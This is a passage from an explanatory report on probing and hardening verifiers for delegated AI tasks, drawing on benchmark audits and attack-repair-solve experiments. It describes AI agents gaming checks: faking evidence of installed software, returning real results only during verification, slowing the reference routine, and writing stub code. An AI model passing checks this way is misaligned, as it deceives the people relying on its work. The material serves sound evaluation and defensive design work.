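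Zhong and colleagues checked the first 49 tasks in which the judge had confirmed a shortcut and found no mistakes. If those 49 were a random sample, the judge would be wrong about fewer than about 6% of the tasks it confirmed. But they were not chosen at random, and checking only confirmed shortcuts could not reveal any that the judge had missed. The 75% also combines serious and minor cases, which *Terminal Wrench* puts in the same category, as *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) points out.

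A judge does much worse when it can't read the prober's reasoning. Bercovich and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate how suspicious each shortcut run looked and compared the ratings with those for 2,352 ordinary successful runs. At a cutoff that wrongly flagged 5% of the ordinary runs, the judge caught 82% of the shortcuts when it saw the complete record and 44% when it saw only the commands and their output. The complete record helps partly because it still contains references to the instruction to find a shortcut. When the researchers rewrote the reasoning to hide any mention of hacking, detection fell most for solutions that used too simple a method or followed only the letter of the specification. These shortcuts look most like honest work, and a person delegating a task would also find them hard to spot in a finished submission.

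For a small task, the person delegating can judge whether a solution is a shortcut. Some cases need that person's judgment anyway, because the answer depends on what the work is for. One task told an agent to capture network traffic and identify the suspicious addresses that a program was contacting. The agent copied the addresses from the program's source code, and the verifier checked only the addresses. Zhong and colleagues count this as a shortcut. Someone who just wanted the list might accept it, but someone investigating an incident might need the traffic to see which addresses the program actually contacted.

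### Several shortcuts in one task

If a task has one shortcut, it often has others. In a SETA task, a server had to take browser screenshots at three resolutions, so the agent had to install and configure a virtual display driver that would report all three when queried. Agents found three unrelated ways to pass without setting up a real display. One faked the verifier's evidence that the software was installed, another faked the evidence that the display was running, and the third faked the evidence that it offered the three resolutions.

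If the author blocks only one of these shortcuts, the other two still pass, so a prober should keep looking after its first success. The prompt for a light probe should request shortcuts that rely on different criteria. Seeing all three also makes the gap in the specification clearer than seeing one would. Every faked item is a sign that a display exists, but none of the criteria required an actual screenshot, which is what the server needed.

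Bercovich and colleagues sorted the 3,632 shortcut runs into kinds, and one run can belong to several. Five of the kinds bear directly on how someone writes criteria:

| Kind of shortcut | Runs | Share of shortcut runs |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the tests but contains no real logic | 2,243 | 62% |
| Makes up the expected output without computing it | 1,071 | 29% |
| Meets the letter of the specification but not its intent | 849 | 23% |
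| Uses a trivially simple method that happens to pass | 339 | 9% |
| Adds unused code so that a search of the program text succeeds | 312 | 9% |

Most of the remaining kinds involve reading the verifier's files or interfering with the machine it runs on. The largest group in the table closely resembles the stub, though a prober can tailor its stub to whatever the tests check.

### With and without the verifier's code

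The audits withheld the verifier's code because they were designed to test how an ordinary agent could pass without doing the work. Someone fixing a specification instead wants to find as many gaps as possible before the work starts, and having the code helps a great deal with that.

The October paper measured the difference on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, with three attempts per task under each condition. The success rates on the original, unrepaired verifiers were:

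| Prober | Attempts that found a shortcut, without the code | With the code | Tasks with at least one shortcut found, without the code | With the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% | 99.3% | 87.3% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5% | 82.4% | 68.6% | 98.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 83.3% | 37.3% | 95.1% |

The researchers chose tasks in which a smaller model had already found a shortcut, so the table doesn't measure how common shortcuts are. It can still be used to compare probers. Gemini 3.1 Pro with the code did better than Opus 5 without it, so access to the code made up for the difference between the models.

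The main argument for giving the prober an advantage over the agent that will do the work is that the prober gets only a few attempts, while the agent may work for hours, learn from every failed check, and come from a stronger generation of models. In many programming jobs, the agent can also read the tests.

Reading the verifier's code can help a prober find a shortcut. In one KernelBench task, the score was the running time of a trusted routine divided by the running time of the submission. A prober that read the verifier noticed that slowing down the trusted routine would raise the score just as well as speeding up its own. A prober could have had this idea from the formula alone, but none of the 49 attempts made without the code used it.

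Fixing flaws that a prober found by reading the code also helps against agents that can't read it. In the October experiments, Opus 5 without the code succeeded in 12.1% of attempts on verifiers repaired with the help of a prober that had the code, compared with 25.8% when the prober had worked without it. When Opus 5 had the code, the figures were 63.1% and 91.2%, respectively.

The drawback of letting the prober read the code is that it finds some shortcuts it would otherwise miss, and fixing these takes time and may make the criteria stricter than they need to be. The June prompt tells the prober to discard any shortcut it would have almost no chance of discovering without the code. The October prompt drops this restriction and assumes an attacker who already knows the defences. The October rule makes sense for a delegated task if the agent will be able to see or run the tests. If the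 tests stay hidden, the author can first deal with shortcuts that need no inside knowledge.

Bercovich (2026) takes a middle course, which he recommends to Terminal-Bench task writers in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*. He adds the tests' signatures (roughly, their names and inputs) to the prompt and checks whether agents succeed more often than expected. He also advises running a "please hack" version of each task and reading the resulting runs before release, and he automated this for every task proposed to the benchmark. In his view, a benchmark that someone can game loses its credibility whether or not the models under test play by the rules. He also advises testing outcomes and not implementations, which is easy to forget after reading a list of shortcuts, because each one tempts the task writer to add a rule about how the agent must work.

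To supplement these checks, Terminal-Bench's maintainers announced that an agent would judge every passing run submitted to the 2.0 leaderboard and that any run with a shortcut would score zero. Submitters can challenge the judge's findings, which is reasonable because some shortcuts are hard to tell from honest work.

### What a failed search is worth

If the prober finds nothing, the specification may be sound or the prober may have missed something. Opus 5 found a shortcut in every one of the same 102 tasks when it could read the code, so a prober missed one whenever it found nothing. In three attempts without the code, Opus 5 found nothing in 13% of the tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol in 31% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 63%.

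Extra attempts by the same model help less than one might expect. If each attempt had the same independent chance p of finding a shortcut, the chance that n attempts all fail would be

(1 − p)ⁿ

Gemini 3.1 Pro found a shortcut in 23.2% of attempts on average, so if attempts were independent, three in a row would fail about 45% of the time. They failed 63% of the time, because some tasks are much harder for a given model than others, and a model that misses a shortcut once will probably miss it again. Showing Gemini the code reduced the failures to 5%. If a first search finds nothing, changing the prober's information or using a different prober is therefore better than repeating the same request.

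A failed search after several repairs isn't conclusive either. In one KernelBench task, the October system found and closed five shortcuts, failed to find another in the next three attempts, and labelled the verifier "robust". Opus 5 then found another way to inflate the measured speed. The paper treats the label as marking where the search stopped, not as a guarantee.

If a prober looks for a shortcut and finds none, that result is still somewhat useful to the delegator, because an agent trying to do the job is less likely to stumble on one. It is much less reassuring if the agent is itself searching hard for a way to pass.

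The prober can also share the blind spots of whoever wrote the specification. If one model drafts the criteria and then probes them, it may repeat its misreading of the task, as can happen when an agent writes both a test and a fix. Zhong and colleagues see an advantage in using a prober from the same generation as the agent, because it is likely to find the shortcuts the agent would use. The prober should therefore resemble the agent but differ from the specification's author. In practice, this means probing with the model that will do the work if a person or a different model wrote the criteria.

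Even a second model that is similar to the agent can miss shortcuts that people find. Zhong and colleagues collected some that human researchers had discovered, and say that finding them takes creative leaps that agents currently miss. So a colleague who reads the criteria for five minutes may find a shortcut that no model proposed.

A prober may also refuse, or ignore the request and do the task honestly, as Opus 4.6 did in over a thousand runs. The October prompt's description of an authorised tester in a sandbox may reduce this, but neither paper counts refusals, so the effect is unmeasured. The light form probably has this problem less often, since the prober only has to identify weaknesses in a document.

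A cooperative prober can also waste attempts by attacking the checking software. The eight published exploits that the two teams tried on Terminal-Bench all interfere with the programs that run the tests and have nothing to do with what a particular task asks for. The maintainers of a public benchmark have to care about such exploits, but someone delegating a report that a colleague will read does not. The prompt can rule them out by defining the submission as the files the agent would hand in and forbidding changes to anything else. The shortcuts that remain are then gaps in the criteria, which the author can close by rewriting the criteria.

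## How is a loophole closed without rejecting good solutions?

An author who finds a shortcut that passes usually adds a criterion or tightens an old one, and the stricter version may also reject correct work. Suppose the task is to sort customer records by age. A program that returns an empty list meets the criterion "ages are in ascending order", so the author changes the criterion to "the output is identical to the reference solution's". The empty list now fails, but so does a correct program that puts two 40-year-olds in the opposite order from the reference, even though the instruction doesn't specify how to order customers of the same age.

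False rejections are easy to mistake for the agent's errors. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which presents a benchmark on reviving old software, lists 28 defects in the benchmark's verifiers. Of these, 24 made the verifiers reject correct work and two made them accept wrong work. In all but one case, the builders had first blamed the model.

### How often tests reject correct work

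OpenAI has audited two benchmarks for tests that reject good solutions. Both take their tests from software developers, who had not tightened them against shortcuts, so the results show how common this problem is even without such tightening.

In an audit published in February 2026, OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. OpenAI found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

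| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow: they require a detail of the reference patch | 35.5% | The request is for type hints in diagrams, but the tests import a helper function by a name that the request never mentions |
| Tests too wide: they check features that the request leaves out | 18.8% | The request describes one bug in a function, but the tests check the fixes for three |
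| Other | 5.1% | |

The first example's tests reject any patch that lacks a function called get_annotation, even if its diagrams are good, because the tests crash before they check anything.

*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, since OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model kept failing. But even if the other 362 tasks were all sound, the 82 faulty ones would be 16% of the benchmark.

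OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, but it withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. An automatic filter had flagged 286 tasks. AI agents reviewed these, with a researcher making the final judgment, and confirmed that 200 were broken (27.4% of the public tasks). In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and identified 249 as broken (34.1%). The true number could be higher because neither review covered tasks the filter had passed.

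Three of the four main faults make correct work fail: tests that enforce a particular implementation, instructions that omit something the tests require, and instructions that point to the wrong behaviour. The fourth, tests that check too little, lets incomplete work pass. The engineers gave that label to 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents to 4.1%.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, then repaired the benchmark after reviewing all 731 tasks. Two audits flagged possible faults in 200 tasks, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking those flags. The team repaired or dropped 480 tasks in total. Fewer than 480 were unfair, because the main fault in 247 of them lay in the grading set-up or the software environment, and many of these needed only a narrower test run. In 156 of the 731 tasks (21%), the tests required something that the instruction contradicted or did not state.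 For example, one instruction told the agent to fall back on a folder's name, so two agents reported "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample" because the reference patch removes ".app".

Hidden tests aren't always this unfair. In the contest described in *SWE-Duel* (2026), one agent plants a bug and writes a hidden test for it, and another agent tries to repair the code. Two of the researchers checked 50 randomly chosen repairs that had failed only the hidden test. They judged 45 to be real failures, three to be correct repairs and two to be unclear. The three correct repairs came from two tasks. This 6% rate of wrongful rejection has a confidence interval of roughly 2% to 16%. It isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's figures, which count faulty tasks rather than rejected submissions.

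### The attack, repair and solve loop

Zhong and colleagues built a system that checks for over-correction while it repairs verifiers. Language models fill three roles, each working in its own isolated copy of the task.

1. Before the loop starts, the *solver* tries the task honestly against the original verifier. If it fails four times, the system leaves the task out, because it would have no way to tell whether a later repair had shut out correct work.
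2. The prober tries to pass without doing the task. If it fails three times in a row, the loop ends.
3. The *fixer* reads what the prober did and changes the test files or the environment to block it. It can't change the instruction. If it concludes that the prober did the task honestly, it can report that and leave the verifier alone.
4. The solver tries the task honestly against the repaired verifier. If it passes, the system keeps the repair. If it fails, the system discards the repair and shows the fixer the record of the failure.
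5. The loop returns to the second step, for up to ten rounds.

Without the solver, the system would reward the fixer for rejecting everything, since a verifier that accepts nothing has no loopholes.

### When one reference solution is the only check

On KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues saved computing time by replaying the reference solution instead of running the solver. The result shows that one correct solution can reveal very little about a repair.

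KernelBench's instructions show agents how to submit their own graphics code through a standard function called load_inline, which the reference solution doesn't use. While blocking real shortcuts, the fixer also disabled something load_inline needs. The reference solution still passed, but the final verifier rejected every honest solution in the researchers' test set.

| Verifier for the KernelBench task | Known exploits that succeed | Honest solutions by Gemini 3.1 Pro that pass | Honest solutions by Claude Opus 4.7 that pass |
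|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 98% | 90% |
| Hardened | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hardened, then relaxed | 0% | 98% | 92% |

The last row required an extra step after the loop. The researchers showed the fixer one honest solution that the verifier had rejected and asked for the smallest change that would let it pass. It took this correction to get the fall from 62% to 0% without rejecting honest solutions.

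The fixer had noticed the problem by itself once, in round 11, when it tested a solution built with load_inline, saw it fail and narrowed the block. Honest solutions by Gemini 3.1 Pro then passed 94% of the time, but those by Opus 4.7 passed only 22% of the time. Opus tended to set up its own connection to a mathematics library and reuse it, and a second defence broke that approach. Gemini usually used the standard software, which the defence didn't affect. A check that used only Gemini's solutions would therefore have missed the second fault, just as the reference solution had failed to reveal the first. Two rounds later, the fixer copied the broad block back in from another task. No permanent check prevented this, and the pass rate for honest solutions returned to zero.

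Loosening a criterion can make known exploits succeed more often. When the researchers applied the same relaxation to the verifier from round 5, the success rate of known exploits rose from 5% to 41%. By round 8, other defences covered the gap, so the relaxation was harmless. Anyone who loosens a criterion therefore has to try the old shortcuts again.

### Three gates for every repair

The October system, described in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, replaces the single honest attempt with three gates. A repair must pass all three. If it is rejected, the fixer receives the reasons and tries again.

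At the first gate, a model reviews the repair by comparing the verifier before and after the change, with the instruction for reference. It blocks repairs that remove or weaken a real check without replacing it, hide the tests, or demand more numerical precision than the benchmark does. It may approve a looser rule if the old one rejected correct solutions. In *TestJack* (2026), a model similarly judges each added test against the instruction before keeping it.

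The second gate replays known good solutions against the repaired verifier, and every one must pass. Before hardening starts, the system collects the reference solution and solutions by weaker models, leaving out any that used a shortcut.

At the third gate, a model tries to solve the task from scratch with only the original instruction, without access to the reference solution or the verifier's code. If it passes, its solution is usually added to the collection for later replays.

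A fresh attempt at the task can expose a fault in a repair that the recorded solutions miss. In one task, the agent had to write a command-line program that classifies images, and the prober had found that a program could look up the answers by filename. The fixer added a check on the images' content and shortened the list of files that go to the verifier. All 11 recorded solutions passed. The fresh solver then split its program between two files, one of which was not on the list, so the program didn't run. The fixer put that file back on the list and kept the image check, and the repair was accepted.

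When a fresh attempt fails, a second solver that can read the verifier's code tries the task, and the fixer sees what happened. If the second solver succeeds, the verifier probably checks for something the instruction doesn't convey, though the first solver may have made a mistake.

To measure what the gates contribute, the researchers removed them and had Claude Opus 5 attempt the hardened tasks, both honestly and as an attacker that could read the verifier.

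| Gates in use | Honest attempts that pass | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 91.2% | 63.1% |
| No replay of good solutions | 87.6% | 65.7% |
| No fresh solution | 91.5% | 73.2% |
| No review | 93.5% | 66.3% |
| None | 71.2% | 57.5% |

With no gates, the verifiers rejected more attacks but also far more honest solutions. Most of the drop in honest success came in the first two rounds, which brought it down to 74.8%. Removing a single gate had a much smaller effect, presumably because the other two catch many of the same faults. Each figure is based on about 300 attempts, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance. On these averages, the fresh solution did not improve honest success, and the evidence for it comes from examples like the image classifier.

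In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) use a slightly different set of gates: the repair must leave the instruction and existing checks intact, the shortcut must fail, and known good solutions must still pass. They point out that the last two gates protect against false alarms. Suppose someone mistakes an honest solution for a shortcut and requests a repair that rejects it. If the verifier judges only results, it treats all correct solutions alike, so no repair can reject this one and accept the others. Every proposed repair therefore fails a gate, and the verifier stays unchanged. This protection is weaker when the verifier doesn't treat correct solutions alike, and OpenAI's audits show that real tests often don't.

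Luo and colleagues note that a failed replay of a blocked shortcut shows only that the one recorded route is closed, and that the same information may be reachable by another route.

### What hardening achieved

The October team hardened 102 Terminal-Bench tasks in two stages. First, they moved grading to a separate, clean copy of the environment that receives only the files the agent is supposed to hand in. Then they ran up to 15 rounds of attack and repair. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5, with three attempts per task.

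| | Original | Separate grading only | After all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempts that pass | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| Attacks that succeed, no hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attacks that succeed, with descriptions of known exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attacks that succeed, with the verifier's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

Separate grading produced more than two thirds of the improvement against an attacker without hints, and it needed no new criteria. It made almost no difference against an attacker that could read the verifier, where nearly all the improvement came from the rounds of repair. Opus 5 with access to the code still found at least one shortcut in 72% of the hardened tasks.

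The honest success rate fell by about two points, which could be due to chance. It fell further on the SETA tasks, from 95.3% to 90.3% for Opus 5 and from 92.5% to 84.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 102 Terminal-Bench tasks had a known shortcut, so these figures show the effect of hardening on vulnerable tasks, not typical ones.

Zhong and colleagues had less success on Terminal-Bench in June. Over 77 tasks, the success rate of known exploits fell only from 50% to 39%. All eight exploits interfered with the software around the tests, and the June system still ran the tests in the environment where the agent had worked. The October figures for the same exploits suggest that this shared environment was the main obstacle, since better criteria help little when a submission can influence how it is checked.

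The honest success rate in the June experiment fell from 76.1% to 65.2%, although a model had solved every repaired task. One honest pass was enough to approve a repair, so each repair could shut out some correct solutions, and the losses added up over ten rounds. In a task about debugging a statistical model, the prober falsely reported that the calculation had converged. The fixer added a test that compared intermediate values with a reference, which blocked the false report but also rejected solvers who had legitimately changed the formula. The researchers compared three versions of the system, and the one that stopped the most attacks also rejected the most honest work.

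Known exploits fell to 0% on KernelBench, but it is an easier case because its tasks share one verifier, so a repair made for one task protects the rest. The researchers measured the results on a single task.

### Why a weaker model's repairs partly hold against a stronger one

In both papers, a weaker model hardened the tasks and stronger models then attacked them. In the June paper, Gemini 3 Flash did the hardening. The success rate of attacks by the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, without hints, fell from 39% to 17% on Terminal-Bench and from 76% to 0% on KernelBench. In the October paper, GPT-5.6 Luna hardened the Terminal-Bench and SETA tasks, and GPT-5.6 Terra hardened KernelBench. Before hardening, Opus 5 could exploit 295 of the tasks without hints. Afterward, it failed all three attempts on 201 of them (68%).

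A repair works against any attacker that would have used the same gap. If a verifier starts using fresh inputs, stored answers stop working for strong and weak models alike. The weaker model only has to find the gap first. It can read the verifier's code, which the stronger attacker usually can't, and it gets many more attempts.

In the June experiments, when Gemini 3 Flash couldn't read the verifier or share repairs between tasks, it found no more loopholes after two rounds on KernelBench, and the system labelled the verifier robust. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate without hints had fallen from 76% to 20%, but Claude Opus 4.7's was 61%, the same as at the start. This may be because the two Gemini models look for similar shortcuts, though one task is weak evidence for that.

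The protection is partial because the weaker model can repair only the loopholes it finds. Much of that protection disappears if the agent can read the tests, because a stronger model can then search the repaired verifier for the remaining loopholes. This is why Opus 5 still succeeded so often when it had the code. The gap was even larger on KernelBench in October. After hardening, Opus 5 succeeded 81% of the time with the code and never without it.

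### One repair or many rounds

The October team also tried gathering up to 15 successful attacks on the same version of each task's verifier, then asking for a single repair that would block all of them.

| Method | Honest attempts that pass | Attacks that succeed, no hints | Attacks that succeed, with the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| One repair, with the gates | 93.8% | 24.5% | 83.3% |
| One repair, without the gates | 83.0% | 18.6% | 72.5% |
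| Up to 15 rounds, with the gates | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

Repeated rounds did better because some shortcuts become worth trying only after a repair blocks an easier one. In one KernelBench task, the agent had to compute averages quickly. The verifier checked a few results first and then measured the speed, so the prober returned correct results during the check and zeros during the timing. The fixer made the verifier check every timed result. The prober then computed the answer once and returned the stored copy, since every timed run used the same input. The fixer then supplied a new input for each run. An attacker facing only the original verifier had no reason to store the answer, because returning zeros was easier.

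Some of the advantage may come from extra computing, since the rounds cost about $1.45 per task, compared with $0.24 for the single repair. The researchers acknowledge that this limits the comparison.

The gains also shrink quickly. Attackers with the code succeeded 96.1% of the time before the first round, 76.8% after two rounds, 72.9% after five and 63.1% after fifteen. Attackers without the code succeeded 13.1% of the time after round five, which left little to gain from later rounds. For a small task with hidden tests, two or three rounds probably achieve most of the possible improvement.

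Lu and colleagues argue that a verifier hardened only once, before training, can miss shortcuts that appear after the model has improved. They trained a small model on 256 programming tasks and repaired each verifier as the model exploited it. Exploits fell from 36.9% of training attempts to 0.06%, and the share of separate test tasks that the model solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 21.7% to 46.7%. They report that repairing verifiers during training also worked better than hardening them once beforehand. For delegated work, the equivalent is to probe a reused specification again when a new model takes over the job.

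### Closing a loophole in a single task

Someone with one task and no such system can do most of this by hand. They mainly need two good solutions, the shortcuts found so far and the do-nothing submission. After every change to the criteria, the good solutions must pass and the other submissions must fail.

The two good solutions should use different approaches, since a second copy of the same approach would not have exposed the load_inline fault either. In the customer-records task, one solution could keep customers of equal age in their original order and the other could reverse them. The criterion "identical to the reference solution's output" would then reject one of the two, and the author would immediately see that it is too strict.

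A person without a finished solution can write two answers by hand for a small input, or have two different models solve a reduced version and check the results. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* recommends investigating the verifier if it rejects separately written solutions that agree with each other. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) uses the same idea to set the expected outputs of new programming contest tests. It takes the right answer from several independently written solutions that the contest has already accepted, and settles disagreements with slower programs that try every possibility. Each test input must also pass a check written from the problem statement alone, which excludes inputs the statement doesn't allow.

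The task author can also probe for correct work that the criteria reject. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a task to add a missing option to a program's help text. A model added the option to the printed text and confirmed that it appeared, but the submission failed the tests because they required the function to return the text instead of printing it.

The wording of the new criterion matters as much as the checks on it. In the earlier task where a service had to wait for its disk, the agent put the required line in a comment. The criterion "the line must be present and must not be a comment" blocks this, but it also rejects every other way of making the service wait. The criterion "the service does not start while the disk is missing" rejects the comment and accepts every method that works. The October fixer is also instructed to test behaviour, so that solutions nobody has thought of still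 pass.

The instruction then has to match the tests. Both repair systems had to leave it unchanged to preserve the benchmark, but a delegator can edit it. Dan and colleagues told their engineers that the instruction must state any behaviour a hidden test checks, but not how the reference patch achieves it. For the "Sample.app" task, they added that the program removes the ending. In the customer-records task, if the order of customers of the same age doesn't matter, the criterion should require only ascending ages and the same records as the input. If it does matter, the instruction needs a line such as "list customers of the same age by surname".

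A specification can state too much. Dan and colleagues deleted passages that copied expected values from the tests, because an agent could return those values without computing them, which is also a risk in delegated work. They also deleted passages that led the agent through the reference patch file by file, but this matters mainly for a benchmark. A delegator who knows a good method can recommend it, as long as the criteria don't reject the alternatives.

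Dan and colleagues tested each rewritten instruction by giving it to a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch. They kept the rewrite only if that engineer's solution passed the hidden tests. In the same way, a delegator can ask a colleague or another model to do a small part of the job from the instruction alone. If an honest attempt fails, either the criterion is too strict or the instruction is incomplete.

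Sometimes no criterion will separate the shortcut from the real work. Zhong and colleagues describe a task that required the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it. Inside the test environment, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion. Whoever wrote the task then has to run it somewhere that leaves evidence of the overwriting, watch the agent do it, or decide that an ordinary deletion is good enough.

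## How are criteria other than test suites probed?

Many delegated tasks have no tests to run. A booking change is checked against a database record, an answer against an expected phrase, a report by a judge's opinion, and a proof against a formal statement. The probes are the same as for code: submitting nothing, something slightly wrong, and the lowest-effort submission that might pass.

| Criterion | Empty | Slightly wrong | Cheapest |
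|---|---|---|---|
| A required final state | The untouched database or file | One step missing, or one value off | A direct edit to the field that the verifier reads |
| A required phrase or answer | An empty reply | The right phrase with "not" in front of it | A list of every possible answer |
| A judge's approval of a report | A blank page | A good report with one invented finding | A fluent report on another subject |
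| A formal specification | An output with no elements | A program that fails on a case the specification leaves out | A program that never triggers the condition |

Most of these submissions correspond to an item in the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu and colleagues published in 2025. Its 43 checks are in three parts, which cover whether only an agent with the intended ability can succeed at the task, whether a positive result means success, and how openly the benchmark reports its weaknesses. They applied it to ten popular benchmarks and found faults under the first part in seven, the second in seven, and the third in all ten. The checks on results are grouped by type of criterion, so someone whose criterion is a database record needs only three of them.

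### A required final state

Probing a final-state criterion means checking that the expected state includes every outcome that counts as success, that the comparison covers what should stay the same as well as what should change, and that a trivial edit is unlikely to produce the expected state.

Suppose an agent has to cancel booking 412 and refund 180 to the card that paid for it, and the only criterion is "booking 412 is marked as cancelled". The untouched database fails this criterion, but an agent that cancels every booking passes, and so does one that changes the status without issuing the refund. The criteria also need to require a refund of 180 to the original card and no changes to other bookings.

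Checking only totals is a common way to leave this kind of gap. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (*Veritas*, 2026) audited the verifiers of several benchmarks, including Agents' Last Exam, a collection of long professional tasks. In one task, the agent processes transaction records, and the verifier compares five totals without checking which customer each transaction belongs to. A submission that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer" got full marks. By running submissions, the researchers confirmed that the verifiers for 27 of the 82 tasks they audited in Agents' Last Exam accept wrong work or reject correct work.

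They probed τ²-bench more systematically, starting from the correct actions for each of 146 airline and banking tasks. They left out one action, or changed one value to a neighbouring one, to create a *near-miss*, which should fail. They also added something harmless, such as an extra look-up, to create a variant that should pass.

| Result on τ²-bench | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The verifier gave the right verdict on every submission | 89 |
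| It rejected the unchanged database but accepted at least one near-miss | 33 |
| The unchanged database passed the comparison | 24 |

On the 33 tasks in the middle row, the verifier caught 53% of the near-misses on average, so an agent that skips a required step there has roughly an even chance of passing. All 24 tasks in the bottom row are airline tasks, and an empty run gets full marks on 23 of them, compared with 19 in the original τ-bench. The verifiers accepted all the harmless variants, but these only added an extra look-up, so they don't show whether a verifier would accept a different route to the same result.

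Damaging a finished file is another way to make a near-miss. On 33 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, Zhang and colleagues cut the reference solution short or corrupted one of its output files, for example by multiplying a number by 1.1 or deleting a record. The official tests accepted 44 of the 133 results. On inspection, 34 of those 44 still met every requirement of the task, and only ten exposed a gap in the tests. Tightening the criteria after every accepted result would therefore have been unnecessary in most cases.

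*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) probes a verifier that checks actions instead of the final state. Agents work in a simulated phone with apps such as email, messages and a calendar. For each task, an annotator lists the required actions that change something, such as sending a message, and the verifier tries to match each one to an action the agent took. The agent can read whatever it likes. The verifier compares identifiers exactly and uses a language model to judge whether free text is equivalent. No action may come before one it depends on, and a timed action may be at most 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late.

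To test this verifier, Froger and colleagues alter action sequences known to be correct. They know in advance which alterations keep a sequence correct and which break it, and they check that the verifier accepts the first kind and rejects the second. By the rules above, swapping two independent messages should make no difference, and replying to the wrong email should make the sequence fail. A person delegating a task can do this on paper by listing the changes that should cause a failure and the harmless ones, which people tend to forget.

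Froger and colleagues acknowledge that these checks catch only anticipated behaviour, and that altered sequences may not resemble what real agents do. They therefore also labelled 450 real runs by hand. The verifier's verdicts matched 98% of the labels. When it passed a run, it was right 99% of the time, and it passed 95% of the runs labelled successful.

When it matches actions, the verifier assumes that no two are equivalent, so a run fails if the agent sends a message through a different app from the expected one. Matching also separates an agent that put a calendar event in the wrong place and then corrected it from one that got it right the first time, which a comparison of final states can't do. Most people would accept the corrected calendar, but correcting an email to a client doesn't undo the first message, and the delegator probably wants to know about it. So the choice between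 checking the state and checking the actions depends on whether mistakes along the way can be undone.

A log can be poor evidence of an action if it records what was requested rather than what happened. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit weaknesses in web applications. One of its checks looked for a particular command in the database's log, but the command could appear there even if the database had never executed it. Zhu and colleagues found that this check overestimated performance by 32.5%. When every attempt passes a step that should be hard, the criterion is the first thing to examine. Agents passed a second CVE-Bench check so consistently in trial runs that the researchers suspected a bug, and they found a shortcut through the network set-up.

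State checks can also reject correct work as they age. OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, reads some results from named elements of live web pages. Changes to those sites broke 13 of the 46 browser tasks that Zhu and colleagues examined and lowered one leading agent's measured score on the browser tasks by 28 percentage points. For a recurring task, replaying a solution known to be correct before each new run would reveal such failures.

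### A required phrase or answer

When the criterion is a phrase, the verifier usually searches the reply for it. In one WebArena task, the agent must find how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport, and the expected answer is 63 minutes. If the verifier only looked for "63", it would accept "it does not take 63 minutes" or a list of every number from 1 to 200. The checklist has an item for each of these cases, and one for answers simple enough to guess.

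A reply that copies out the whole database passes some of τ-bench's airline tasks, but an empty reply passes most of those too. According to Zhu and colleagues, only 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks are graded by searching the reply for an expected answer copied from the database. WebArena also searches the reply and ignores anything irrelevant in it. This weakness and an unreliable model judge together inflated agents' scores by 1.4 to 5.2%.

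The same gap can appear in a numerical score. One task in the Agents' Last Exam audit is to find the genes that behave differently between two groups of samples. Precision should be the share of submitted genes that are correct, but the verifier computes it over the true genes only. Wrong entries therefore don't lower the score, so an agent has no reason to leave any gene off its list.

The simplest fix is to require one answer in a fixed place, such as a last line of "Answer: 63 minutes", and to ignore the rest of the reply. The list and the negated sentence then both fail. The instruction has to state the format, because verifiers that assume an unstated format reject correct answers. Zhu and colleagues cite a study in which such assumptions lowered measured performance by 5.3%. The verifier should also accept "1 hour 3 minutes".

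A fixed format doesn't stop a lucky guess. If a task asks k independent questions with m equally likely answers each, the chance of guessing them all is

(1/m)ᵏ

An agent that guesses has a 50% chance of passing one yes-or-no question and about a 1.6% chance of getting three four-option questions all right. A delegator who needs a yes or no can make guessing less likely to succeed by also asking for details that the agent would find only by doing the work. For "does the contract allow early termination?", those might be the clause number and the notice period, which the verifier checks along with the answer.

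Sometimes the expected answer itself is wrong. In a sample of 500 tasks from BIRD, a benchmark in which models translate questions into database queries, 11.65% of the reference queries were incorrect. Zhu and colleagues estimate that, at this error rate, the first-place system's true rank could be anywhere from first to thirteenth. For a single task, it's enough to work out the expected answer in two different ways before using it as a criterion.

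### A judge's verdict on a written deliverable

A report or a memo has no single correct text, so the verifier is usually a language model that judges it against a list of requirements. Suppose the task is to explain, from the attached data, why customers cancelled last quarter. The person delegating the task can first give the judge an empty report, a well-written report on why customers signed up, and a sound report with one invented cause of cancellation. All three should fail. The set also needs a sound report in different words, which should pass, because otherwise a judge that rejects everything would get every case right.

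In an early demonstration of how badly a model judge can fail, Zheng, Pang and colleagues built a "null model" in 2024 that gave the same response to every question. It won 86.5% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark scored by such a judge.

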